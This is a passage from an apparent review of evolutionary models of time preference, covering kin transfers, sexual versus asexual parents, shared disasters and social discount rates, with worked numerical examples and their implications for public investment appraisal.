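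### Why a mother may save nothing for a daughter of her own age

The example so far has no transfer of the kind Rogers relied on. Robson and Szentes add one by letting a two-year-old mother save food for the child she had at age one. The child will receive it at age two, the mother's current age. Savings meant for children who die go to those who survive, so the expected return is still R.

Almost all the terms cancel for this transfer. All two-year-olds have the same amount to eat, so an extra unit affects the child's survival as much as it would have affected the mother's, and their reproductive values are also equal. This leaves the interest factor R, divided by 2 for relatedness and by λ for population growth. If R is below 2λ, the mother does best to save nothing for the older child.

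In the numerical example, R is 1 and 2λ is about 2.5, so her gene would gain only 40 per cent of what it lost from each unit she saved for this child. Yet she saves for her newborns at the same interest factor. Transfers to newborns reach a stopping point because each extra unit does less for a child who has already eaten. A same-age transfer has no such point, because even its first unit falls short by a fixed proportion.

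Rogers had expected crowding to bring the return on investment into line with his rate. Robson and Szentes test this by making the return fall as total saving rises, so that the population eventually stops growing. The return does settle, but saving for newborns determines its level. Dividing every survival chance in the numerical example by 1.25 makes the population constant. Stored food must then shrink by a fifth each period, whereas Rogers's formula would require it to double. Mothers still save for their newborns, but not for a child who will be the age they are now.

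In a longer version, Robson and Szentes test whether these results come from allowing so few kinds of transfer. People can now give any amount to any living relative and save any amount, but they cannot borrow. Two-year-olds then also feed their one-year-olds directly and save for the children they will have at three. Several combinations of saving and giving are now equivalent to same-age transfers, but people use none of them.

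### Food for growth and food for births

A child's need for food changes as it grows, which the three-age example leaves out. In Chu and colleagues' model, an animal gets more energy as its body gets bigger, and divides this energy between growth, births and staying alive. Under the conditions they consider, the best plan is to grow without breeding and then breed without growing, roughly as people do. The discount rate on energy differs between these two stages of life:

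while growing: ρ = return on growth + rise in the cost of growth

once breeding: ρ = g + μ + rise in the cost of a birth

The return on growth is the extra energy per year that an animal gains by putting one unit of energy into its body. The yearly percentage increase in the energy needed for a little more growth or one more birth also matters. If the energy needed for a birth is rising, food is worth more now than later.

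In this invented example, the population and the cost of growth are constant, and breeding starts at age 20. All figures are percentages per year.

| Age | Return on growth | Mortality | Rise in the cost of a birth | Discount rate on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | | | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | | | 8 |
| 18 | 3 | | | 3 |
| 25 | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 35 | | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 45 | | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The rate of time preference falls during childhood because a bigger body gains less from further growth. Childhood mortality plays no part, as in Mell and colleagues' later model. The rate rises again in adulthood because mortality increases and births take more resources, as eggs deteriorate and miscarriages become more common.

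Chu and colleagues derive this U shape from these assumed changes in returns and costs and do not estimate it from data. Their formula also stops working at menopause, when no amount of food can produce another birth. Tannira and Bettencourt cite a 2023 meta-analysis that finds a U-shaped pattern in people. Their explanation, that rewards grow more slowly with age while mortality rises, accounts for the rising half of the U but not for the fall in childhood.

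Faster population growth can even make a young animal more patient. Suppose a meal at age 15 builds a bigger body and so adds births throughout adult life, at an average age of 30, while a meal at age 20 adds births immediately. If population growth rises by one percentage point, births at 30 lose about a tenth of their value relative to births at 20. The earlier meal therefore loses value relative to the later one, so the discount rate between them falls.

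### Transfers as loans without repayment

A child with a discount rate of 20 per cent would gain a great deal by borrowing from adults. Chu and colleagues point out that repayment could not evolve, because an adult that repaid its elders would have less for its own reproduction. But if each generation feeds the next, every individual receives food when young and gives it when older, which has much the same effect as borrowing and repaying.

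The implied interest rate is the population growth rate. The economist Paul Samuelson described this rate in 1958 and called it the biological interest rate. Suppose the population grows by 1 per cent a year, everyone survives, and 30-year-olds feed 10-year-olds. There are 1.22 children for each adult, so if each adult gives one unit, each child gets 0.82. Each person therefore receives 0.82 units at 10 and gives up one unit at 30, which is equivalent to borrowing at 1 per cent a year.

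If the child's discount rate averages 8 per cent over those twenty years, the 0.82 units are worth as much to its fitness as 4 units at age 30, and it gives up only one. Family lines that make such transfers therefore outgrow those that do not. As children get more to eat, the return on further growth falls, and their discount rate falls with it. If transfers involved no waste, they would expand until the discount rate at every age equalled the population growth rate, which was almost zero for most of human history.

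Chu and colleagues expect selection to stop short of that. A child can use only so much food at once, fathers may not know which children are theirs, and a parent's death can waste everything already invested in a dependent child. So the U flattens but does not disappear. Transfers evolve most easily from adults who lose few births by giving, such as women past menopause, who lose none.

The calculation treats parents and children as genetically identical. Whether sexual reproduction would make people less patient, as Rogers believed, was still an open question.

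### Comparing asexual and sexual parents

In 2012 Robson and Szentes, with Emil Iantchev, returned to the question of how sexual reproduction affects patience. They left out transfers between people of the same age, which had made the earlier example too awkward to show this effect. In the new model, adults have a given amount of food and a given number of births at each age. They cannot store the food, and they divide it between their own survival and that of their newborns.

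In the asexual population, a parent divides its food so that

p₀′(r) = p′(s) × v

where r is the food each newborn gets, s is what the parent keeps, and p₀ and p are the survival chances of newborn and parent. The parent's reproductive value next period is v. In the sexual population, two parents pool their gifts and share the children, and the condition becomes

½ × p₀′(r) = p′(s) × v

For example, suppose adults can live for two periods and have one unit of food in each. Each unit given to newborns produces the same number of survivors, however well fed the newborns are. An adult that keeps s units for itself in the first period has a probability of 0.8√s of surviving to the second, when it gives all its food to its newborns. Crowding reduces newborns' survival until the population is constant.

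An asexual parent compares raising children now with raising them next period. It should keep food until the marginal gain in its chance of survival falls to one per unit of food, at s = 0.16.

A unit of food that a sexual parent gives now counts for half, because half of it feeds children without the parent's gene. Half of next period's children also lack the gene, but a parent that survives to feed them gains a mate's food as well. The couple gives two units, half of which feed carriers of the gene, so the gene gains as much as if one full unit had gone to carriers alone. Compared with giving now, survival is therefore worth twice as much to a sexual parent as to an asexual one. The sexual parent should keep food until one more unit adds only one half to its chance of survival, at s = 0.64.

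| | Asexual parent | Sexual parent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of food kept in the first period | 16 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Chance of living to the second period | 32 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Food in the second period that makes up for one unit less in the first | 3.1 units | 1.6 units |

Sexual parents favor themselves at their children's expense, and they are also more patient than asexual parents. We measure patience by comparing a unit of food in one period with a unit in the next. Either unit can go to newborns, and relatedness halves the value of both, so it cancels. The comparison then depends on the parent's chance of being alive to receive the later unit, which is higher for sexual parents. The mother in Rogers's model instead chose between food for herself and food for her daughter, so relatedness reduced only the value of the daughter's food.

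Robson and colleagues prove that, for any number of adult ages, sex reduces what parents give to newborns at every age when they have a choice, and raises the parents' own survival. They prove that sex also makes adults more patient, but only for the case where a newborn's survival rises in proportion to its food, as in the illustration. If each extra unit of food helps a newborn less than the last, sex also changes how the effect of extra food varies with the parent's age, and this change could tend to make adults less patient. Before the last period of childhood, sex has no effect on patience.

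Biologists would attribute the parents' selfishness to relatedness, while economists would call the children a public good, to which each parent contributes too little. Robson and colleagues suggest that the incentive to give would still be halved if only mothers fed the young. In the illustration, however, the bias would then disappear, because the expected help from a mate makes survival so attractive. A surviving mother would have only her own food to give, so next period's children would also count for half, and she would keep 16 per cent, like an asexual parent. The paper also mentions that couples may get round the problem by falling in love or through the cooperation that can develop when people deal with each other repeatedly.

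### Impatient young adults and patient older ones

Robson and colleagues also wanted to explain why young adults seem to discount more than mortality and population growth justify, and older adults less. In both versions of their model, sexual and asexual, the amount of later food that makes up for losing one unit now is

(λ/p) × p₀′(r now)/p₀′(r next period)

The first part is the basic result, ρ = g + μ. The second part compares how much a unit of food would help newborns in the two periods. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until about the age of 45. If they pass on more as they produce more, a 25-year-old's newborns will be better fed next year than this year, so a unit of food is more useful now and the parent should be impatient. After 45, output falls, so next year's newborns will get less and a unit is more useful later.

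For example, suppose newborns' survival rises with the square root of their food and the population is constant. If a 25-year-old has a mortality rate of 1 per cent and transfers that grow by 4 per cent a year, the growth adds 2 percentage points, for a discount rate of 3 per cent. If a 55-year-old has a mortality rate of 3 per cent and transfers that shrink by 4 per cent a year, the decline subtracts 2 points, for a discount rate of 1 per cent.

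This is the Ramsey equation again, with η equal to one half. The young adult's extra impatience applies to food, while pure time preference is still g + μ. The effect also seems too small to explain the high discount rates people show in experiments. With the same mortality and the same η, a rate of 12 per cent would require transfers to grow by 22 per cent a year, or more than 700-fold between ages 15 and 45. With an η of 2, growth of 5.5 per cent a year would be enough, but transfers would still have to rise fivefold between those ages.

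Robson and colleagues assume that transfers follow output, and confirm this only for a special case. They think the argument can carry over to modern societies because income still rises and then falls with age, and because people cannot borrow freely enough to even out their consumption. Someone who could borrow that freely would have little reason to be impatient merely because they expected a higher income later.

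Their account of adults conflicts with Chu and colleagues'. In one model, older adults discount at less than g + μ because they have less food to give, which makes each later unit more useful. In the other, they discount at more than g + μ because each birth takes more food as they age, which makes later food less useful. The models also differ on young adults, since the food needed per birth may still be falling in the first years after maturity. Both effects could occur at once, and neither paper measures them. Evidence of a U shape does not distinguish the models, because rising mortality raises older people's discount rate in both.

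The models agree more closely about children. In the 2012 model, too, children's discount rates do not depend directly on mortality or population growth. Children are impatient if food reduces their risk of death more at younger ages, as Robson and colleagues assume.

### What is left of the relatedness argument

Rogers's main idea is still sound. Selection should lead a parent to act as if it were adding up its own reproductive prospects and those of its relatives, allowing for relatedness and discounting for population growth. Robson and Szentes credit him with this idea and replace only his measure of reproductive value.

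The factor of one half also remains in trades between a parent's survival and a child's. If mother and daughter are equally well provided for at the same age, the daughter must still gain 2e^(gT) times what the mother loses for the gene to break even. But this is the return at which a mother would be indifferent to a transfer she may never make, so it does not predict the interest rate. It also does not measure how patient she is about her own food, since relatedness can cancel from that choice.

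The 2012 model disproves the general claim that sex makes people impatient, but it is too narrow to establish that sex usually makes them patient. It allows transfers only to newborns, with effects that last one period, and it leaves out grandparents and older children, who are important in human families. Robson and colleagues explain that models with more kinds of transfer soon become too complicated to solve, because what a parent gives can depend on the ages of its own parents and grandparents.

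Robson and Robalino argue that the evolved rate can account for moderate discount rates in modern people. Higher rates require another explanation, and Robson and colleagues suggest adding disasters that kill many people at once to their model. Such disasters can make pure time preference appear to exceed g + μ.

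## Shared disasters and discount rates above the basic result, from 2009

The basic result, ρ = g + μ, leaves much of people's impatience unexplained. Long-run population growth was close to zero and hunter-gatherer mortality is 1 to 4 per cent a year, so the formula predicts a discount rate of about 1 to 4 per cent. Some estimates of people's discount rates reach 12 to 20 per cent.

In 2009, Robson and Samuelson proposed that droughts, epidemics and hard winters, which raise many people's risk of death at once, could explain the impatience that the basic result leaves unexplained. Such disasters can keep a population from growing in the long run even if it grows quickly in most years.

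### Why shared deaths slow growth

A type grows more slowly in the long run if its members all share the same luck, even if each individual's odds are unchanged. This applies to the risk of death as well as to births. Suppose 90 per cent of people survive a good year, 70 per cent survive a bad one, and the two are equally common. Average survival is 80 per cent, and two years at that rate would leave 64 per cent of people alive, but one good year and one bad year leave only 63 per cent. Survival rates multiply from year to year, so long-run growth depends on their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the rates vary.

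### Why the trade-offs stay the same

A disaster that kills the same share of people at every age does not make people more impatient, even though it makes the future less certain, because it does not change how births at different ages trade off against each other. Robson and Robalino give a short proof.

Let n be the rate at which a population would grow if nobody died. Let s be the share of people who survive a given year, which varies from year to year but is the same for all ages, including newborns. Deaths then reduce the population without changing its mix of ages, so we can calculate the growth from births first and take off the deaths afterwards. Once the mix of ages has settled, the population after t years is

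N(t) = N(0) × e^(nt) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_t

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the long-run growth rate:

g = n + average of ln s

The timing of an individual's births affects only n. The survival term is the same for every type, so the type with the highest n takes over, however bad the disasters are. To keep n unchanged, an individual that gives up one birth this year needs e^n births next year. The evolved discount rate is therefore n, which we can also write as

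ρ = g − average of ln s

Mean mortality, μ, is minus the logarithm of the average s. The formula reduces to the basic result if s is constant. If s varies, the average of its logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average, so ρ is greater than g + μ.

### A crash every fifty years

Suppose births alone would make a population grow by 4 per cent a year, and ordinary deaths reduce this to 2 per cent. Each year there is also a 1 in 50 chance of a crash that leaves 37 per cent of people alive. Growth at 2 per cent multiplies the population by 2.7 over fifty years, but on average one crash in that time divides it by 2.7, so long-run growth is zero.

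Mean mortality is about 3.3 per cent a year, with 2 percentage points from ordinary deaths and the rest from crashes. The basic result would therefore give a discount rate of about 3.3 per cent, but the evolved rate is 4 per cent.

We can check this by working out what an individual loses by delaying a birth for a year. In a normal year, the population grows by 2 per cent and the individual has a 2 per cent risk of dying, so it takes about 1.04 later births to replace the one given up. In a crash year, the individual has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving both the crash and ordinary risks. But the population also shrinks to 37.5 per cent of its previous size, so each later birth makes up a larger share of it, and it still takes 1.04 later births to replace the one given up.

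The crashes therefore do not make people more impatient. If people had the same births and the same average risk of death but died independently, they would also discount at 4 per cent, and their population would grow by 0.7 per cent a year. When the deaths are shared, that growth disappears but the discount rate stays the same, so adding long-run growth to mean mortality gives a discount rate that is 0.7 percentage points too low.

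Even this excess depends on how we average mortality. The 3.3 per cent figure comes from averaging the share of people who survive each year. If we instead average the yearly death rates, counting a crash year as 1.02, the average is 4 per cent and the basic result holds exactly. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) gives an example of this kind. The death rate is equal at all ages and changes for everyone at once, and long-run growth is the same as if the rate stayed at its average. The evolved discount rate is 4 per cent on either method, but 3.3 per cent is the risk an individual faces, so it is the better figure to compare with that individual's patience.

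### How severe the crashes must be

The next table shows what different crashes would imply if long-run growth were zero and ordinary mortality were 2 per cent. The last column gives the number of children each woman would need to bear, spread evenly between the ages of 15 and 45, if children died no more often than adults.

| Yearly chance of a crash | Share left alive | Mean mortality | Evolved discount rate | Children per woman |
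|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 37 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 6 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 5.5 per cent | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 5.5 per cent | 9 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.7 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 12.0 per cent | 43 |

The two middle rows use crashes that Robson and Robalino propose. They start from the birth rate of the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, and calculate that without deaths the population would grow by 5.5 per cent a year. Either kind of crash would cancel that growth. The rarer, deadlier crash produces a larger excess over mean mortality (2.5 points instead of 1) because it slows long-run growth just as much while killing fewer people on average.

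The last row shows that shared disasters cannot explain a discount rate of 12 per cent. Crashes would have to leave fewer than one person in a hundred alive every fifty years, which is hard to believe, and for the population to recover, women would need to have 43 children each, far more than women have. Robson and Robalino aim only to explain a rate of about 5 per cent, which they say covers most estimates made outside laboratories. They suspect that the higher rates found in experiments partly reflect something other than time preference.

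Even 5.5 per cent is probably too high, because it leaves out the extra deaths of children. If half of all children died before they could reproduce, on top of the risks adults face, the effect would be the same as halving the birth rate, and the evolved discount rate would be 2.9 per cent.

### The saw-tooth history

The population in the example repeatedly rises steadily and then drops sharply. The anthropologists Gurven and Kaplan suggested a history of this kind to explain why modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, although their ancestors' numbers hardly changed over the long run. The rises last much longer than the drops, so researchers usually arrive during a rise. Robson and Samuelson point out that their model makes this account precise. In the model, the discount rate adapts to growth between crashes, even though the crashes eventually cancel that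 growth.

This also lets us estimate the evolved rate without knowing how often crashes happened, by adding adult mortality to the growth rate in years without a crash. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) covers five hunter-gatherer populations, whose growth ranged from 0.2 per cent a year among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to 2.6 per cent among the Ache. With adult mortality of 2 per cent, the evolved rate would be between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent. A population with average hunter-gatherer births and deaths would grow by 1.1 per cent a year, giving an evolved rate of 3.1 per cent.

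These figures assume that past populations grew as fast between crashes as their modern counterparts do, which Gurven and Davison doubt. They calculated how often populations would have to suffer a disastrous year for their size to stay constant in the long run. In the worst year they modelled, child mortality is five times its usual level and adult mortality twenty times. They say such a year would kill about the same share of people as the epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in Amazonia, roughly 30 per cent. The Ju/'hoansi would need such a year only every 110 years, but the average hunter-gatherer population would need one every 21 years and the Ache one every 7. Gurven and Davison found no record of disasters so frequent and severe among the fast-growing groups.

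They consider it more realistic that people in the past also had fewer children and died more often in ordinary years. If women had five children and ordinary mortality was 20 per cent higher, a disastrous year every 120 years would be enough. But losing 30 per cent of the population every 120 years cancels growth of only 0.3 per cent a year, so the saw-tooth would raise the evolved rate just 0.3 points above ordinary mortality.

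Other assumptions about past disasters have similarly small effects. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* simulates how people spread across the landmass that is now Australia and New Guinea. It assumes a 14 per cent chance in each generation of a disaster that kills about half the people in an area. With generations of 28 years, such disasters would add about 0.35 points to the evolved rate, of which only 0.1 points would exceed mean mortality.

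Robson and Robalino reply that crashes with a yearly chance of 1 per cent could easily leave no trace in the geological record. They also cite a 2023 genetic study by Hu and others, which infers that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. If this is right, our ancestors survived a loss of 99 per cent. But the argument works only if such losses happen about once a century, and a single one has almost no effect on average growth over a million years.

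The excess over the basic result also depends on how widely people shared each disaster. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* describes prehistoric populations that grew, collapsed and sometimes died out locally. If a drought empties one valley and people of the same type move in from the next, the type has lost only some of its members. In the extreme case where people spread out evenly every year over many regions whose crashes are independent, the total population grows according to average survival, and the excess disappears. In the example with a crash every fifty years, the population would then grow by 0.7 per cent a year. If crowding reduced births until growth stopped, the evolved discount rate would fall from 4 to 3.3 per cent.

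The causes of crashes are less of a problem for the theory. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* reviews simulations in which people deplete their food supply and their numbers rise and fall in cycles, so bad years tend to follow crowded ones. The proof allows for this because it depends on the average of ln s, not on the order of good and bad years. But it requires each bad year to affect all ages equally, which may not be true of a famine.

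### When disasters affect some ages more

An epidemic may be worse for the old in one year and for the young in another. Robson and Samuelson show that if such shocks vary by the same amount at every age and are not perfectly correlated across ages, the evolved discount rate falls as people get older.

This happens because shocks at different ages partly cancel out. Suppose individuals have a third of an offspring on average at each of ages one, two and three, if they live that long, and there is no other reason to discount. Half of a type's reproductive value then depends on the survival of newborns, a third on survival from age one to two, and a sixth on survival from age two to three. Independent shocks cancel best when these shares are equal, and later births make them more equal. The variance of the type's growth falls by about 1 per cent if a tenth of an offspring is moved from age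 one to age two, and by about 5 per cent if it is moved from age two to age three.

Lower variance means faster long-run growth, so delay is less harmful than it would be if shocks affected all ages equally, and this effect is stronger at later ages. The discount rate is still higher than g + μ as long as the differences between ages are small.

Robson and Samuelson call this pattern a present bias. But the discount rate depends on age, as in Rogers's model, so the pattern doesn't lead to preference reversals. Their proof covers only small differences between ages, so it predicts a gentle decline in impatience over a lifetime and doesn't explain why people discount so steeply over a few days.

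Shocks to newborns can have the opposite effect. Older parents may be larger or better fed, so a bad year may affect their newborns differently from those of younger parents. Suppose parents of every age have the same number of offspring each, and the population contains 100 parents of age one, 80 of age two and 64 of age three. The youngest parents have the most newborns as a group, so shocks to those newborns cause the most variation in growth. Delaying births from age one to age two moves them to a group with 20 fewer parents, while delaying them from age two to age three moves them to a group with only 16 fewer. The first delay therefore reduces variation more, and the discount rate rises with age.

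Robson and Samuelson use this second case, which they do not present as realistic, to show that the pattern of discounting depends on which ages disasters affect. We do not know which ages they affected among human ancestors.

### When nobody survives

A disaster that kills everyone cannot favour either patience or impatience, because selection depends on some types leaving more descendants than others. Collins (2013), in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives the example of a population that either doubles or dies out in each generation. People's rate of time preference makes no difference if everyone dies, so it adapts to the generations in which the population doubles. The risk of extinction therefore adds nothing to the evolved rate, but it can still give people who think about it a reason to discount the future.

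Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the risk of human extinction with the risk of individual death. In their model, humanity dies out each year with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. People have no other reason to prefer earlier consumption. A selfish person discounts at about M + m, because dying alone is as bad for that person as dying with everyone else. Someone who adds up the satisfaction of all the members of a family line discounts at about M + m − b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, m is 2 per cent and M is 0.1 per cent, the selfish person discounts at about 2.1 per cent a year and the person who counts the whole family line at about 0.1 per cent.

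Population growth lowers the discount rate in this model because satisfaction is added up across people, so a later year counts for more when more people will be alive to enjoy it. In the evolutionary models, growth raises the rate because a later birth will make up a smaller share of a larger population and so counts for less under selection.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" perspective. They argue that individual mortality still adds to the discount rate in a constant population, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes and so births only partly make up for deaths. But parents in a constant population have two children on average, who together replace the copy of a rare gene lost when a parent dies. By this count, births fully make up for deaths and only M remains, as it does for someone who cares about the whole family line.

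The paradox in the paper's title is that recognising a risk of extinction, for example from a pandemic or AI, should make people less willing to invest in preventing it, because they discount the future more when it may not happen. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk of extinction itself, but even these are worth less if the remaining risk is high. In a constant population, the expected future lasts 1/M years. Permanently lowering the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points adds 1,000 years if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent, but only about five years if it starts at 1 per cent.

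## Patience on behalf of the group, 2009 to 2014

The individuals in the models so far save for themselves or for their own descendants. But a well or a flood bank serves a whole village, and may do so long after its builders have died. The social discount rate is the rate at which someone discounts later benefits to a community.

Two models derive this rate from selection. *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* (Sozou, 2009) starts from the fact that neighbours are often relatives in a "viscous" population, where individuals tend to stay near where they were born. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes, 2014) starts from competition between groups.

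### How long neighbours stay relatives

Sozou's population lives in a very large number of patches, each with a fixed number of members, N. Individuals reproduce asexually and die at a rate μ, and a newborn replaces each one that dies. A share d of newborns move to a randomly chosen patch, and the rest stay. Occasionally, at a rate c per patch, a copy of one whole patch replaces all the members of another.

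An individual's average relatedness to the members of its patch, including itself, settles at

R = 1/(1 − d + dN)

With 20 members and a tenth of newborns leaving, R is about 0.34. While the individual lives, its own offspring make up for the arrival of strangers, so this average does not change. After its death nothing makes up for them. Seen from the present, without knowing how long the individual will live, each death in the patch has a chance d of bringing in an unrelated immigrant, so expected relatedness falls at the rate dμ. The patch may also be wiped out, which adds c:

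R(t) = R × e^(−(c + dμ)t)

The value of a later benefit to the patch falls at the same rate. A later benefit to the individual itself requires the individual to be alive, so the two discount rates are

benefit to the individual: ρ = c + μ

benefit to the patch: ρ = c + dμ

The individual rate is the basic result for a constant population, because c + μ is the total death rate. The social rate is lower unless every newborn leaves home. Suppose μ is 3 per cent a year and c is 0.2 per cent:

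| Share of newborns that leave | Individual rate | Social rate | Value now of a patch benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.90 |
| One tenth | 3.2 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.78 |
| One half | 3.2 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 0.43 |
| All | 3.2 per cent | 3.2 per cent | 0.20 |

If nobody leaves, only the risk to the whole patch counts, much as only the risk of extinction counts for a family line of constant size in Growiec and Prettner's model.

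The social discount rate does not depend directly on the number of members, although Sozou points out that larger patches might lose fewer newborns or be harder to destroy. The results also hold for sexual reproduction if the sexes are equally common and have the same birth and death rates. Low relatedness to neighbours makes a community benefit worth less at any date, but the discount rate depends only on how fast relatedness falls.

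### Patient but not generous

A low social discount rate does not mean that individuals will make sacrifices for their neighbours. In the patch of 20, an individual's own extra birth adds 0.69 copies of its genes. The newborn counts as 1, but it has a nine in ten chance of staying and displacing a neighbour related by 0.34. An extra birth to a randomly chosen member adds only 0.034, because a newborn that stays displaces someone who is, on average, just as closely related. That is exactly a twentieth of 0.69, so the whole gain comes from the individual's own one-in-twenty chance of being the parent, and its neighbours' extra births add nothing.

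Helping the patch take over another is different, because the new members displace strangers. A takeover adds 20 individuals related by 0.34, or 6.9 copies, which is as much as ten births of one's own. At a social rate of 0.5 per cent, an individual should give up a birth now for a 13 per cent chance that its patch will take over another in fifty years, provided the patch still exists then. To give up the same birth for later births of its own, it should require about five of them in fifty years, provided it is still alive then.

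Enforcement makes individuals more willing to invest in the community. Suppose each member can spend its effort on its own births or on births that go to random members of the patch. An individual acting alone should choose the shared option only if it produces more than 20 times as many births as the private one. If a rule binds everyone, the individual should support the shared option whenever it produces more births than the private one. Sozou's human example is a ban on dumping waste. The social discount rate stays at c + dμ, because enforcement raises the value of present and future community benefits in the same proportion.

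Lehmann and Rousset (2011), in *The evolution of social discounting in hierarchically clustered populations*, confirm that the social rate is constant when migrants choose their destination at random. They then let migrants prefer nearby groups, with families clustered into villages, villages into clans, and so on. A descendant who moves to a nearby group may have children who move back, so relatedness to the home group can fall quickly at first and slowly later.

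For example, suppose half the value of a group benefit fades at 5 per cent a year, as descendants move around the village, and the other half at 0.5 per cent, as they leave the district. The average discount rate is 2.5 per cent over the first ten years, but 0.5 per cent between years 100 and 110. Lehmann and Rousset therefore expect selection to favour present bias about benefits to the group, and possibly inconsistency over time. Someone who still lives in the group ten years later would discount the next ten years at 2.5 per cent, instead of the lower rate they first applied to those years.

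In one example with ten million individuals, selection favours concern for future benefits to an individual's own group and village (about 100 individuals) and has almost no effect on concern for anyone further away. It can also favour harming the most distant groups. Their members are less closely related to the individual than the population average, so helping them mostly helps competitors.

### Family savings and public works

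In Robson and Szentes's growth model, each generation leaves the next private capital, which individuals save, and public capital, which people decide on collectively. They assume that selection among individuals shapes private saving and selection among groups shapes public saving. In equilibrium, private capital must return at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public capital.

A much simpler case shows how a gap of this size can arise. Suppose a village has a constant population and generations of 29 years. Families can plant fruit trees for their own children, and the village can dig a canal for everyone's children. Because relatedness between parent and child is one half, families stop planting when giving up one more basket of food yields only two baskets for their children. Over a 29-year generation, that return equals Rogers's rate of 2.4 per cent a year.

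The canal serves every child in the village, so it does not matter which of them carry a particular gene. Selection among villages therefore favours the golden rule, which in a constant population means digging until giving up one more basket yields only one basket for the next generation, a return of zero. This makes the gap in returns between trees and the canal 2.4 percentage points. The gap would be 2 points if generations were 35 years long and 3 points if they were 23.

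Sozou's example has a similar gap, 2.7 points when a tenth of newborns leave, but for a different reason. An individual may die before it receives its own benefit, but the patch survives and the individual's children inherit the fruit trees.

The village example works only if families leave capital to grown children who are about as well off as their parents were, but the same two economists showed in 2008 that parents may leave such children nothing. It is also unclear what the two kinds of capital were during most of human evolution, since Robson and Robalino say hunter-gatherers had little opportunity to save or borrow.

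### Is selection among groups strong enough?

In the canal argument, how much villagers save depends on what benefits the village. The main objection is that selection within groups usually works against such sacrifices, and works faster than selection between groups. Collins and colleagues report that biologists still dispute how useful group selection is and more often use inclusive fitness, as Sozou does. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on relatives, and Collins and colleagues note that the modern form of group selection is mathematically equivalent to it. Whether such saving can evolve therefore depends on how much groups differ and how much a contributor loses to its neighbours, not on the choice of method.

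Suppose people contribute to the canal voluntarily. A village where everyone contributes has 10 per cent more children than one where nobody does, but within each village contributors have 3 per cent fewer children than non-contributors. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the inherited variation in willingness to contribute lies between villages and 95 per cent within them. Selection among villages then favours contributing with a strength of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while selection within them opposes it with a strength of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Contributors would die out unless more than 23 per cent of the variation lay between villages.

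Collective decisions can solve this problem. If the village makes everyone contribute, people who wanted a smaller canal give as much as those who wanted a bigger one. Nobody gains by being less willing, so the opposing 2.85 disappears and even the weak selection among villages is enough to favor willingness. This also explains why selection among groups might govern the canal but not the trees. The village would gain by moving work from the canal to the trees, because the next generation would lose one basket and gain two, but each family decides for itself how much to plant.

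The model therefore makes two demanding assumptions, that groups can enforce their decisions and that inherited dispositions influence those decisions. Enforcement takes effort, which people can avoid by leaving it to others. If a leader diverts the canal to his own fields, selfishness again has an advantage within the group.

Groups must also stay distinct. If a tenth of each generation leaves and unrelated people take their places, saving for the village's next generation loses a tenth of its value, and the gap shrinks from 2.4 points to about 2. If half of each generation leaves, saving for the village loses half its value, as saving for one's own child does, and the gap disappears. In many societies one sex moves away on marriage, so a single village could realistically lose half of each generation. The competing groups would then have to be larger, such as clusters of villages that intermarry,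 leaving fewer groups for selection to act on.

Sozou's model produces a lower social rate without strong competition between groups. But it predicts only how fast concern for the community fades, and that concern may be very weak to begin with. Robson and Szentes's more specific prediction, a gap of at least 2 to 3 points, depends on the stronger assumption that selection among groups determines public saving.

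### What governments can take from the models

Governments often use the return on private investment to discount the benefits of public projects. Robinson (1990) describes two arguments for relying on private rates. The democratic argument is that governments should follow their citizens' preferences, and so discount as citizens do in their own decisions. The opportunity cost argument is that a public investment should earn at least as much as the private investment it replaces.

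Both models weaken the democratic argument, because they predict that the same citizens are more patient about their community than about themselves. *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments* (Howard, 2013) makes a similar point without the biology. Private investors give up their own consumption for more of their own later, whereas public projects benefit society as a whole. In an experiment by Shapiro, mostly with low-income women in Ahmedabad, India, people were more patient when choosing payments for others or for a group than when choosing for themselves.

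A difference of 2.5 percentage points in the discount rate can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a flood barrier costs 100 and will prevent 500 of damage fifty years from now. At a private rate of 5 per cent, that benefit is worth 44 today, which is less than the barrier costs. At 2.5 per cent it is worth 145, so the government should build the barrier.

The opportunity-cost argument still applies, however. The same 100 invested privately at 5 per cent would grow to 1,147, so the people at risk of flooding would be better off receiving that money instead of the barrier. But private savings go to the investors' heirs. The case for the barrier therefore depends on whether the government can transfer the proceeds to the people it wants to protect, and neither evolutionary model helps answer that question.

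Sozou's model gives no discount rate for decisions that affect all of humanity. In the model, a disposition to help one's community spreads because it helps locals more than outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders to compete with. Sozou suggests that people care about problems such as climate change because their ancestors' concern for the long-term general good nearly always benefited kin. If so, the concern is a by-product of selection, though not necessarily a mistake.

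### Evolved and justified rates

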